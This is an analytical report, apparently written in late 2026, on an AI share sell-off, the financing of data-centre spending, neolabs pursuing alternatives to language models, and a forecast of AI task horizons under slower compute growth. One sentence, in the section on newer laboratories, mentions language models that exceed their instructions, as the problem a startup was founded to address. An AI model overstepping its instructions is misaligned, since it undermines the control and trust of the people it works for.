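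Investors had several reasons to sell. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) first cites interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had raised in September for the first time in over three years. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to build because their construction depends on borrowed money. In the November elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising to slow the construction of data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a personal scandal, and American regulators were investigating the company's accounting.

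Some of the selling had little to do with views about AI. Hedge funds were selling shares to reduce their borrowing, and the Bank of England thinks this made the price moves larger, Dow Jones reports.

None of these causes was a failure of the technology, whereas in the AI winters funders had lost faith in the research they were funding. The start of this fall looks more like the effect of a rise in the cost of money, the kind of shock that the studies of startups describe best.

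Prices then partly recovered. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the shares rose 30% in a day. They had fallen 47.5% from their October peak, so they were still about a third below it. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price on 24 November. AI shares were still recovering on 1 December, when the Nasdaq closed at 24,800, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). APA's *US-Börsen* (2026) attributes the gains partly to a media report that OpenAI had ambitious plans for revenue and investment.

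Three days later, on 4 December, AI shares fell after media reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below the company's own target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.8% that day after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Oracle, which builds data centres for AI companies, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, and the day's losses wiped out Wall Street's gain for the week, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

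### Spending plans before and after the sell-off

At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The top of the range had been $720 billion in June, and Meta had just raised the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion, even though Nvidia's shares had been falling for three weeks.

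The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine companies, including Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, will rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That implies about $465 billion in 2025. TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, and has raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%. In August the credit rating agency S&P forecast AI infrastructure investment of more than $1.3 trillion in 2027 by six American companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

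Even in the optimistic forecast, spending growth slows from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. The increase in dollars would be larger, about $570 billion compared with $490 billion, but the percentage matters more because AI progress has depended on compute multiplying each year. By that measure, the industry was heading for the second of the four degrees of crash, slower growth, before the sell-off began. The sell-off fits the first degree, in which share prices fall and spending continues.

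These forecasts all predate the worst week, and the evidence since then is indirect. Besides Nvidia's higher forecast, it includes a statement from the memory-chip maker Micron that it had already sold 75% of what it can make in 2027. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that there was no compelling evidence yet that the spending boom had peaked, according to Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). Ambarella, which makes image-analysis chips for cameras and other devices, reported cancelled and delayed orders, but its customers were reacting to the soaring price of memory.

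Strong order books show that buyers had not changed their minds by late November. They are weaker evidence about 2028, since a company that wants to spend less will usually honour its existing orders but not place new ones. The largest companies normally update their spending forecasts with their quarterly results, so the next good evidence of their plans should come in late January or early February 2027.

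Companies can also scale back in small ways without announcing a cut. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, pulled back from a planned share listing in October. A J.P. Morgan strategist says in Mathis (2026), *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, that investors had begun to distinguish among AI companies and among the ways they raise money. If that continues, the weaker builders could run out of money while total spending keeps rising.

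### How much of the money is borrowed

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. S&P expects it to be negative for its six companies in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. In September, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised a Bank of America analysis in which Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler with positive free cash flow.

The same analysis suggests dependence on lenders is smaller than this sounds. Bank of America added up forecasts for eight companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius. Between 2026 and 2028, it expects them to earn about $3.3 trillion in cash from operations and spend $3.7 trillion on capital. If nobody lent them anything or bought new shares, they would have to cut that spending by $400 billion, or 11%.

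That is a rough lower limit. Microsoft's spare cash does not help CoreWeave, so the weaker companies would have to cut much more than 11%. The $3.3 trillion also includes money that AI customers have yet to pay, and a crash that began with disappointing sales would shrink the companies' own cash while frightening their lenders. Dividends and share buybacks take cash too, though companies could stop the buybacks.

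Higher interest rates alone would make little difference to the largest companies. An extra percentage point of interest on all the AI-related bonds that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell in 2026 would cost about $3 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the four largest companies' planned spending. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, wrote to members of the European Parliament on 6 November that heavy borrowing had already raised hyperscalers' costs in both dollars and euros. Lagarde (2026) added that euro-area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly.

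Whether lenders will lend matters more than the interest rate they charge, and their willingness has already wavered once. In July 2026, the extra interest investors demanded on AI companies' debt jumped, and some companies postponed bond sales. Bank of America calls this a rehearsal. It expects companies in that position to sell shares or convertible bonds instead, or to cut their capital spending. Before share prices fell in the autumn, the bank estimated that selling shares costs more than 11% a year, compared with about 5% after tax for hyperscalers' debt.

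Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Its 2026 figure is lower than the Bank of England's, presumably because the two count different things, but both expect the need for finance to grow. The plans for 2027 therefore require lenders to provide considerably more than in 2026, and traders expect American interest rates to rise further that year.

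### Promises that do not appear as debt

Hyperscalers have also made commitments that are not yet recorded as debt. A hyperscaler may sign a lease for a data centre that another company will build and own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease until it starts using the building, even though it cannot easily back out after signing.

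Meta keeps the full debt for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana off its balance sheet because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture that built it. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this arrangement and reports two recent estimates of such commitments. The ECB found more than $4 trillion at eight companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, found more than $3 trillion at seven. Bank of America's estimate of $3.1 trillion had grown by $1.3 trillion in three months.

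In the short run these contracts protect spending, as promised chip purchases do, but over several years they could reduce it. The ECB warns that if profits disappoint, the debt will gradually move onto companies' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings. Companies would then find it harder to borrow just as their earlier commitments came due, and new projects are easier to cancel than old contracts. A crash that starts this way could leave spending almost unchanged for a year or two, then cut it sharply.

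### Is it a bubble?

Official warnings have become more specific over the past year. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned of a possible "sharp correction" in the value of big technology companies (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, still thought the risks to the financial system looked moderate. But *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) noted that share prices had run far ahead of what bond prices implied, and that the boom would last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. By November the European Central Bank was comparing the rapid move into debt with the dot-com bubble and the American mortgage boom that ended in 2008.

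The ECB's main difficulty is that nobody can easily tell how much demand comes from outside the industry, which vice-president Boris Vujčić blames on circular financing in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). For example, if a chip maker invested $10 billion in a laboratory that spent it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker would report $10 billion in sales, though no customer outside the two companies had paid anything. The sales would be genuine, and they might prove sensible if the laboratory later earned the money back, but they would not be evidence that it will.

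Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and some of the profit they report comes from raising the value they put on those stakes. A long fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce their reported profits even if their cloud businesses were doing well.

Those who think investors are panicking point to growth. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, more than double a year earlier. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Croucher, blamed a "perfect storm" that included the elections, the Federal Reserve and the trouble at Nvidia, and thought selling was a mistake.

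Nvidia's revenue shows that the boom continued into the autumn, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it largely consists of the spending that the warnings are about. Whether the boom is profitable depends on what people outside the industry spend on AI, and OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging that. The company took in $13 billion in 2025, and by November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Few companies of that size have grown so quickly. But the November figure was roughly the same as two months earlier, and the company had been aiming for just over $60 billion.

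Two flat months are a short record, and OpenAI's customers may have moved to its competitors. Xinhua links the shortfall to a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. By September, the price of using leading models had also fallen more than 50% from its peak in June, as cheap open models closed much of the gap with them. A company's revenue does not change if its price per token halves while its customers use twice as many tokens, so OpenAI's customers may well be using more AI than ever.

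AI companies could fail even as demand for AI grows. In the telecom crash, traffic and revenue kept growing while the companies that built the networks failed. The ECB's review lists competition from cheaper models and doubts about financing among the things that could lower AI companies' valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The evidence for real demand is strong, but the evidence that customers will pay enough to justify trillions of dollars of building is much weaker. If they don't pay enough, that alone could cause a funding crash.

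### Who would cut first

Microsoft could pay for its plans out of its own earnings, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay for most of theirs. Their managers are more likely to react to shareholders than to interest rates. By September, investors had already begun to reward companies that stood to gain from spending less. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners argues that slower spending would free up cash and make the boom last longer. If these four companies cut spending, it would probably be because shareholders wanted the money back, and the companies could choose what to cut. Oracle has less choice because its borrowing costs have risen sharply, and selling shares at a three-year low would be an expensive way to replace loans.

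The neoclouds are the most exposed to higher borrowing costs because they depend heavily on loans. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN all sank on 4 December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Many lenders will lend to these companies only because a richer company backs them. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed some of them a minimum income for six years.

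A financing package arranged around Broadcom, another chip maker, shows roughly what such backing is worth. Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of the $35 billion in debt. The guaranteed notes paid 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed notes paid 8.5%, a difference of $275 million a year on $10 billion of debt. The guarantee itself is worth somewhat less than that, because part of the gap reflects the unguaranteed notes' lower priority for repayment.

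Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting other companies in this way. Wood thinks fear that Nvidia would stop backing neoclouds was driving much of the selling. If it did stop, he expects the most speculative demand for compute to disappear and prices to fall for everyone else. Some neoclouds would fail, but laboratories that rent chips would gain.

A fall in share prices affects laboratories more directly than hyperscalers, because laboratories pay for growth by selling shares. Anthropic listed just in time, raising $93 billion. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, about half of it over the next five years, or roughly $90 billion a year, so the money raised would cover about one year. Revenue will cover part of the rest, but if Anthropic had to raise money again after its share price had halved, it would need to sell twice as many shares to raise the same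 sum.

OpenAI has the same problem, though its shares are not publicly traded. Shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell 14.5% on 20 November, and a backer has less to invest when its own shares are falling. A laboratory short of money could try to renegotiate its contracts for compute, raise its prices or drop research that brings in no revenue. Contracts are hard to renegotiate because the supplier has often borrowed against them. Raising prices would be difficult while cheap models are improving. Cutting research is the easiest of the three, and listed companies did the same in 2008.

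The fall would probably affect startups later. Venture firms can keep investing money they raised before the sell-off, but they return cash to their backers mainly when their startups go public or are bought by larger companies. If companies such as Firmus postpone their listings, pension funds and endowments get less money back and have less to put into new venture funds. The effect on new laboratories might take a year or more to appear, and it would be hard to separate from the shift already under way towards a few giant deals. Croucher, who thinks the industry needs more discipline, concedes that a long crash could deprive promising startups of funding along with speculative ones.

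Chinese companies spend less than American ones and are probably less exposed. If TrendForce counts spending the way the American companies do, Oracle and the four Chinese firms together account for at most $237 billion of the $957 billion planned for 2026, so the Chinese share is under a quarter. American interest rates matter less to a company that can borrow at home, and state money plays a larger part in China. Cheaper models also threaten American companies' revenue, and several of the developers selling them are Chinese. A crash confined to American markets might therefore barely slow Chinese laboratories, but a collapse in the price of AI services would hurt them too.

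Governments would struggle to replace much of the lost private funding. The American government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds in early December, and the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks. It also thinks AI investment may be helping push up interest rates around the world. If so, a crash would make public borrowing a little cheaper.

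Politicians can affect the boom without spending anything. Voters in the November elections backed moratoriums on new data centres, and Democrats won the governorship of Texas, one of the states where companies are building most. Bank of America thinks shortages of power, slow permits and long construction times may limit the build-out more than a lack of capital. If it is right, some of the spending planned for 2027 may not happen even if share prices recover, and companies would hold the money until they found somewhere to build.

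## What the present boom pays researchers to try

Most of the money in the AI boom goes into data centres, which companies use mainly to train and run large language models. If a crash only cut this spending, research might lose little variety. If the boom is also paying for unusual ideas, as earlier booms did, a crash could end work on some of them. AI researchers have concentrated on one family of methods and in a few companies, but investors have also put billions of dollars into new laboratories whose founders think the leading approach is incomplete or wrong.

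### Signs that research has narrowed

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), published two years before ChatGPT, Joel Klinger and two colleagues analysed the topics of AI papers on a public preprint server and found that their variety had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and needs a lot of data and compute.

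A newer measurement also supports this. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the key terms of scientific papers in pairs, on a scale from 0 for two papers that use the same terms in the same proportions to 1 for two with no terms in common. After 2022 the average distance stayed flat in physics and mathematics but fell in computer science. The researchers think this happened because computer scientists were converging on deep learning and generative AI, as they usually do on new areas, rather than because they were using language models as a research tool.

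But computer science is much wider than AI. Its papers would grow more alike if people moved into AI from other specialities, even if AI research stayed as varied as before.

According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and companies built all ten of the largest models in 2023. Universities have neither the compute nor the private data to build such models. Klinger and colleagues found that company research was narrower than university research. If that is still true, the move into industry would reduce the variety of research even if nobody changed their mind about which ideas are promising.

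Research on the weaknesses of language models has also settled into a stable mix of topics. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of that research, finds that the mix fluctuated until the second quarter of 2023. Reasoning is the leading topic among the computational linguists who write most of these papers, but they are still studying language models when they study why the models reason badly.

A field that converges on one method will improve faster for a while if that method works much better than the rest. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the leading design also benefits from momentum, because everyone shares the same tools and benchmarks. It adds that this design may be only a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve even though a quite different design would be better. Nobody can test this directly, since the better design would be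 one that researchers have not yet built.

Studies of papers also miss some of the variety in research. Several of the new laboratories publish little or nothing, and nearly all use neural networks, so a count of topics would include them under deep learning with everyone else. They differ mainly in what their systems learn from.

### Laboratories with other plans

Investors call the AI companies founded in the past two years "neolabs". Veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Nvidia alone has backed 48, by the count in *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs* (Dominguez, 2026). Some are building language models much like everyone else's, but a handful have raised large sums to try something different.

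Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised the most money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 solely to build a safe AI system more capable than people. It has no revenue, and only 33 people on LinkedIn list it as their employer. SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026, when Nvidia added an investment that the press put at $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

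SSI describes its approach only as a new research direction, and it published no results in its first two years. Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested after getting rare access to the secret work, and that SSI's compute would grow tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the same announcement. Nvidia's investment is some evidence of promise, but Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, so it has more reason to invest than an ordinary backer. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close, but no launch seems to have followed by early December.

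Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and now chairs AMI Labs. He considers language models a dead end, as he explained at a conference covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change so they can plan what to do. LeCun's design, called JEPA, predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out most of the detail. If a cup slides off a table, such a system should predict that it will hit the floor, without trying to predict where every shard will land.

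The results so far are mixed. In May, preprints from LeCun's circle gave theoretical support to the way JEPA systems learn but showed that current models are brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, an AMI executive said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

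David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In September it hired three people who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 system that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. Its public announcements have been about staff and computing, not results. It is unclear how far the method will work outside games. A computer can play a game millions of times and get a clear score, but few real tasks have either advantage.

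Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning, is trying a cheaper approach. He founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. That is roughly the power a human brain uses, and about a thirty-fifth of what one H100 chip can draw. The main obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with ideas from an existing algorithm, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network can keep learning. He also says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, so he sees some value in the leading approach.

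World Labs, which the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, has produced more. Its Marble platform generates explorable three-dimensional scenes, and it released another model, Atlas, to developers in November, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. By then World Labs (2026) had announced that it would join the chip maker AMD. Odyssey, which also simulates the physical world, raised €267 million in June from backers including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

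So the boom does fund radical research, but it gives a few teams very large sums. Ignoring inflation, Ineffable's seed round alone would have paid for 200 average first rounds in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample. SSI, AMI and Ineffable have together raised about $14 billion, if the reports about Nvidia's investment are right. That is less than 2% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend on capital in 2026 alone. The three companies' share of research money must be larger, because hyperscalers use many of their chips to serve customers, but the hyperscalers' budgets are still much bigger.

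### Back to research, or still scaling?

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), Sutskever explained why he expects new ideas to matter more. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when laboratories could improve their models by adding data, parameters and compute. He expects further scaling to keep helping but not to bring another leap like those of the past decade. Models are still much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He therefore thinks the field is returning to an age of research.

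Good ideas have sometimes needed little compute at first. In 2017 the Google team that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, trained its largest version for three and a half days on eight chips. A laboratory with a few hundred chips could run an experiment of that size many times. But the transformer changed the field because others made it far larger, and SSI itself now wants ten times its present compute.

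People who expect scaling to keep working can point to recent results. Dominguez summarises a Google DeepMind model in which methods become 3 to 6 times as efficient each year and investment grows 2.5-fold. Effective compute, which counts better methods as extra chips, grows at least tenfold a year once faster chips are included. He also reports METR's finding that the length of software task AI agents can complete now doubles every 88.6 days, after doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That length rose from about one hour to seventeen hours in thirteen months.

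The last figure is in the range where METR's measurements are unreliable. Even if the true length were half that, it would still have increased more than eightfold, compared with less than fourfold at the old pace.

This progress also weakens an argument that LeCun and others make against language models. A language model writes one piece of text at a time and builds on what it has already written, so its errors can accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each step would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To move from one-hour tasks to much longer ones, agents must have made errors less often or learned to notice and correct them. Both can happen without a new kind of system.

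The two sides disagree less than it first appears. DeepMind estimates that better methods contribute more each year than extra investment does, so scaling already depends on a good deal of research. Sutskever also led the work behind OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers. The idea was new, and laboratories then scaled it up as they had earlier ones.

Researchers still disagree about whether improving language models will eventually give them the abilities they lack, such as continuing to learn from experience, or whether those abilities require a different starting point. The evidence so far favours the first view for software tasks, which METR can measure. There is less evidence on physical skills, the main target of world models.

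As long as scaling is profitable, other approaches are harder to pursue. A laboratory with a new approach has to show that it could overtake language models, which will be much better by the time the laboratory has a working system. Investors who see reliable returns from scaling have less reason to wait for an alternative.

### Who has cash and who needs more

How long a laboratory can last depends on how much compute it uses. At September's rent of $3.28 an hour, 10,000 H100 chips in constant use cost about $290 million a year. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would cover that for nearly four years, not counting salaries. With 40,000 chips, the money would run out in less than a year. AMI is in much the same position. Laboratories with long contracts or newer chips would pay different prices, but they also have to choose between using more compute and lasting longer. A cautious laboratory can survive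 a short crash by running smaller experiments.

SSI looks safest because it has few salaries to pay and could rent 100,000 H100s for about four years with $12 billion. But it has probably spent some of the $7 billion, and Nvidia has not published the terms of its investment. If Nvidia is paying in instalments, SSI has even less cash in hand.

Financing risk would be greatest just when a laboratory's idea started to work. If AMI built a small system that planned well, it would want to train a much larger one, and a billion dollars might not be enough. A crash at that point could stop work on an approach that had succeeded at small scale.

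Newer laboratories are more exposed to a funding crash. Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, launched Metis Reasoning in October to deal with models that invent facts or exceed their instructions. The London company was reportedly raising a large round (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*) while AI share prices were falling.

Investors were still funding startups, though. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists 23 American deals worth $1.1 billion in the week to 21 November, the worst week for shares. Two weeks later AlleyWatch listed 30 deals worth $9.5 billion. One or two giant rounds can account for such a jump, and investors often agree terms weeks before an announcement, so these figures are weak evidence about 2027. In December Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised a $1.2 billion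 seed round for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

Dean's success may not help people with shorter records. When venture funding tightened in 2023, American startups raised 808 Series A rounds, about half as many as in 2022, according to figures from the equity-management company Carta that Dominguez cites. Among companies from the startup programme Y Combinator, the slowdown hit strong and weak founding teams about equally, which fits the idea that investors hold back because they expect others to.

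Many neolabs also share a backer, Nvidia. Its stakes in private companies were worth $65.5 billion in November, up from $22 billion in January, according to Technopolis News' *Participações da Nvidia em startups chegam a US$ 65,5 bilhões* (2026). The company invested $58 billion in the first nine months of its financial year, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Nvidia can afford to keep funding a small laboratory for as long as it likes, which would remove the financing risk. But its profits come from the same boom, so it might cut back just when other investors did.

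This nearly became a practical problem in November. While Jensen Huang was out of office, investors expected Nvidia's temporary chief executive, Colette Kress, to make fewer and smaller investments. For a few days, the prospects of dozens of laboratories depended partly on who ran the company. Huang's return may have eased that worry.

### What would end, move or gain

A crash would be most likely to end the unusual approaches that need a lot of compute, have nothing to sell along the way and run short of cash before they have results. Metis would be at risk if it failed to close its funding round, as would many of the less famous neolabs. Ineffable could outlast a short crash. In a long one, large-scale learning by trial and error might end up at Google, which rents Ineffable its computing (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*) and used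 to employ Silver and several of his colleagues. Nobody has reported such a plan.

Research is more likely to continue after a laboratory closes if the laboratory has published it. If AMI closed, other researchers could continue the work in the JEPA preprints. Only a few dozen people know SSI's ideas, and if SSI closed, they might join different companies with different priorities. The companies building world models have also become secretive, to delay competition while their work is at an early stage.

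World-model research is the most likely to move inside large companies, and World Labs was already moving to AMD before the worst of the share sell-off. Chip makers want software that needs their chips, and makers of robots and games can use simulated worlds. Amazon, AMD and Nvidia have all invested in Odyssey and would be natural buyers. World Labs' leaders will keep running their team at AMD, so the research should continue, at least for now. But it will have to support AMD's plan to build hardware, software and models that work together, and projects that don't fit may have a harder time getting chips.

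Oak Lab might gain from a crash. Its approach aims to run on 20 watts, so a shortage of money for compute would do it little harm, although the research could need far more power than the finished system. It would also benefit from cheaper chips and from being able to hire researchers who had lost better-paid jobs. But fewer AI researchers now have the kind of university post that let neural-network specialists wait out the last AI winter.

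The cause of the crash would matter even more. If language models stopped improving and investors lost faith in them, the laboratories that had predicted this would have the strongest case for funding, unless investors responded to their losses by cutting funding across the board, as many did after the internet bubble burst. If money became scarce while language models kept improving, their developers would still have customers, while laboratories pursuing alternatives would depend entirely on investors. The fall in share prices in late 2026 looks much more like this second case, so a funding crash that grew out of it would probably leave AI research narrower than it is now.

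## A forecast of AI capabilities if computing power grows more slowly

Even if a crash narrowed research, language models would keep improving for a while on the compute that companies already own or have ordered. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower that improvement might be. They forecast the time horizon, so their dates are only as reliable as that measure.

### What the time horizon measures today

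METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a given chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because agents are more reliable on easier tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

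*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could finish tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. In November 2026, METR published results on a set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the seven-month doubling that Whitfill and colleagues started from.

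The figures for long tasks are less reliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the others.

Equal multiples of time horizon are also not always equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, so recent doublings are easier to compare.

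METR's time horizon measure mostly covers work that a computer can check. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How compute becomes a longer horizon

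Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon, Y, depends on the product of training compute, C, and the quality of methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Methods improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E. The researchers describe this with a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is larger, the same experiments produce a smaller percentage gain once the methods are already good.

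If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, methods settle into steady growth too, at λ/β times that rate. Harder ideas eat up part of each year's extra experiments, and the rest becomes progress. At recent rates of growth the settling takes only months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore it. The growth of the horizon is then:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model is possible only if ε is constant. If training and experiments also keep their shares of total compute, every term on the right is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

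Whitfill and colleagues put ε at 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compared with 3.5-fold for methods. These growth rates can be added as natural logarithms, 1.265 for methods and 1.39 for compute. Multiplying their sum by 0.454 gives 1.2, which means the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, matching the old trend. This match doesn't test the model, because the researchers derived the figure for methods from that trend, though an earlier study had reached a similar figure by another route.

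Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues find that if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring probably wouldn't continue at that pace in a funding crash, so the reduction would move back towards 50%.

### A test on two families of models

Under the model, each doubling of compute should lengthen the horizon by the same percentage if the methods stay fixed. This can be tested on families of AI models that a company has built in the same way at different sizes. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

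The regression used a single slope for all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those starting levels (an R² of 0.906), over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the 405-billion-parameter model to make full use of its compute. The researchers corrected for this by estimating the least compute that would have reached the same training result with a better balance of model size and text. This correction raised the R² to 0.949.

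Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from two families and still shows some curvature. Fithian's result raises another concern, because models of that generation probably had horizons of minutes, close to the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. In that range, a small gain in ability would lengthen the horizon a lot, so the elasticity could be lower for tasks that take days.

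### OpenAI's plan as a mild slowdown

To turn the rule into dates, the researchers reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and other data, then projected it to 2030 using the company's spending forecast. They assumed that the number of calculations chips provide per dollar would keep growing at the past rate. In this projection, compute grows almost as fast as before until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

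Slower growth in computing power delays the forecast date at which models can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability by four years, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after growth slows. For example, if growth halved, a milestone that was one year away would become two years away, and one that was four years away would become eight.

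The forecast's dates are already out of date. A working month is about 4.2 working weeks, or roughly two doublings of task length, so on the old trend AI should have reached week-long tasks about fourteen months before month-long ones, in late 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached week-long tasks by November 2026. The reasoning about delays can still hold, but it has to start from a faster pace of progress.

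### If compute stopped growing

OpenAI's planned slowdown is voluntary, and a crash could be harsher. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory's compute for training and experiments stays constant.

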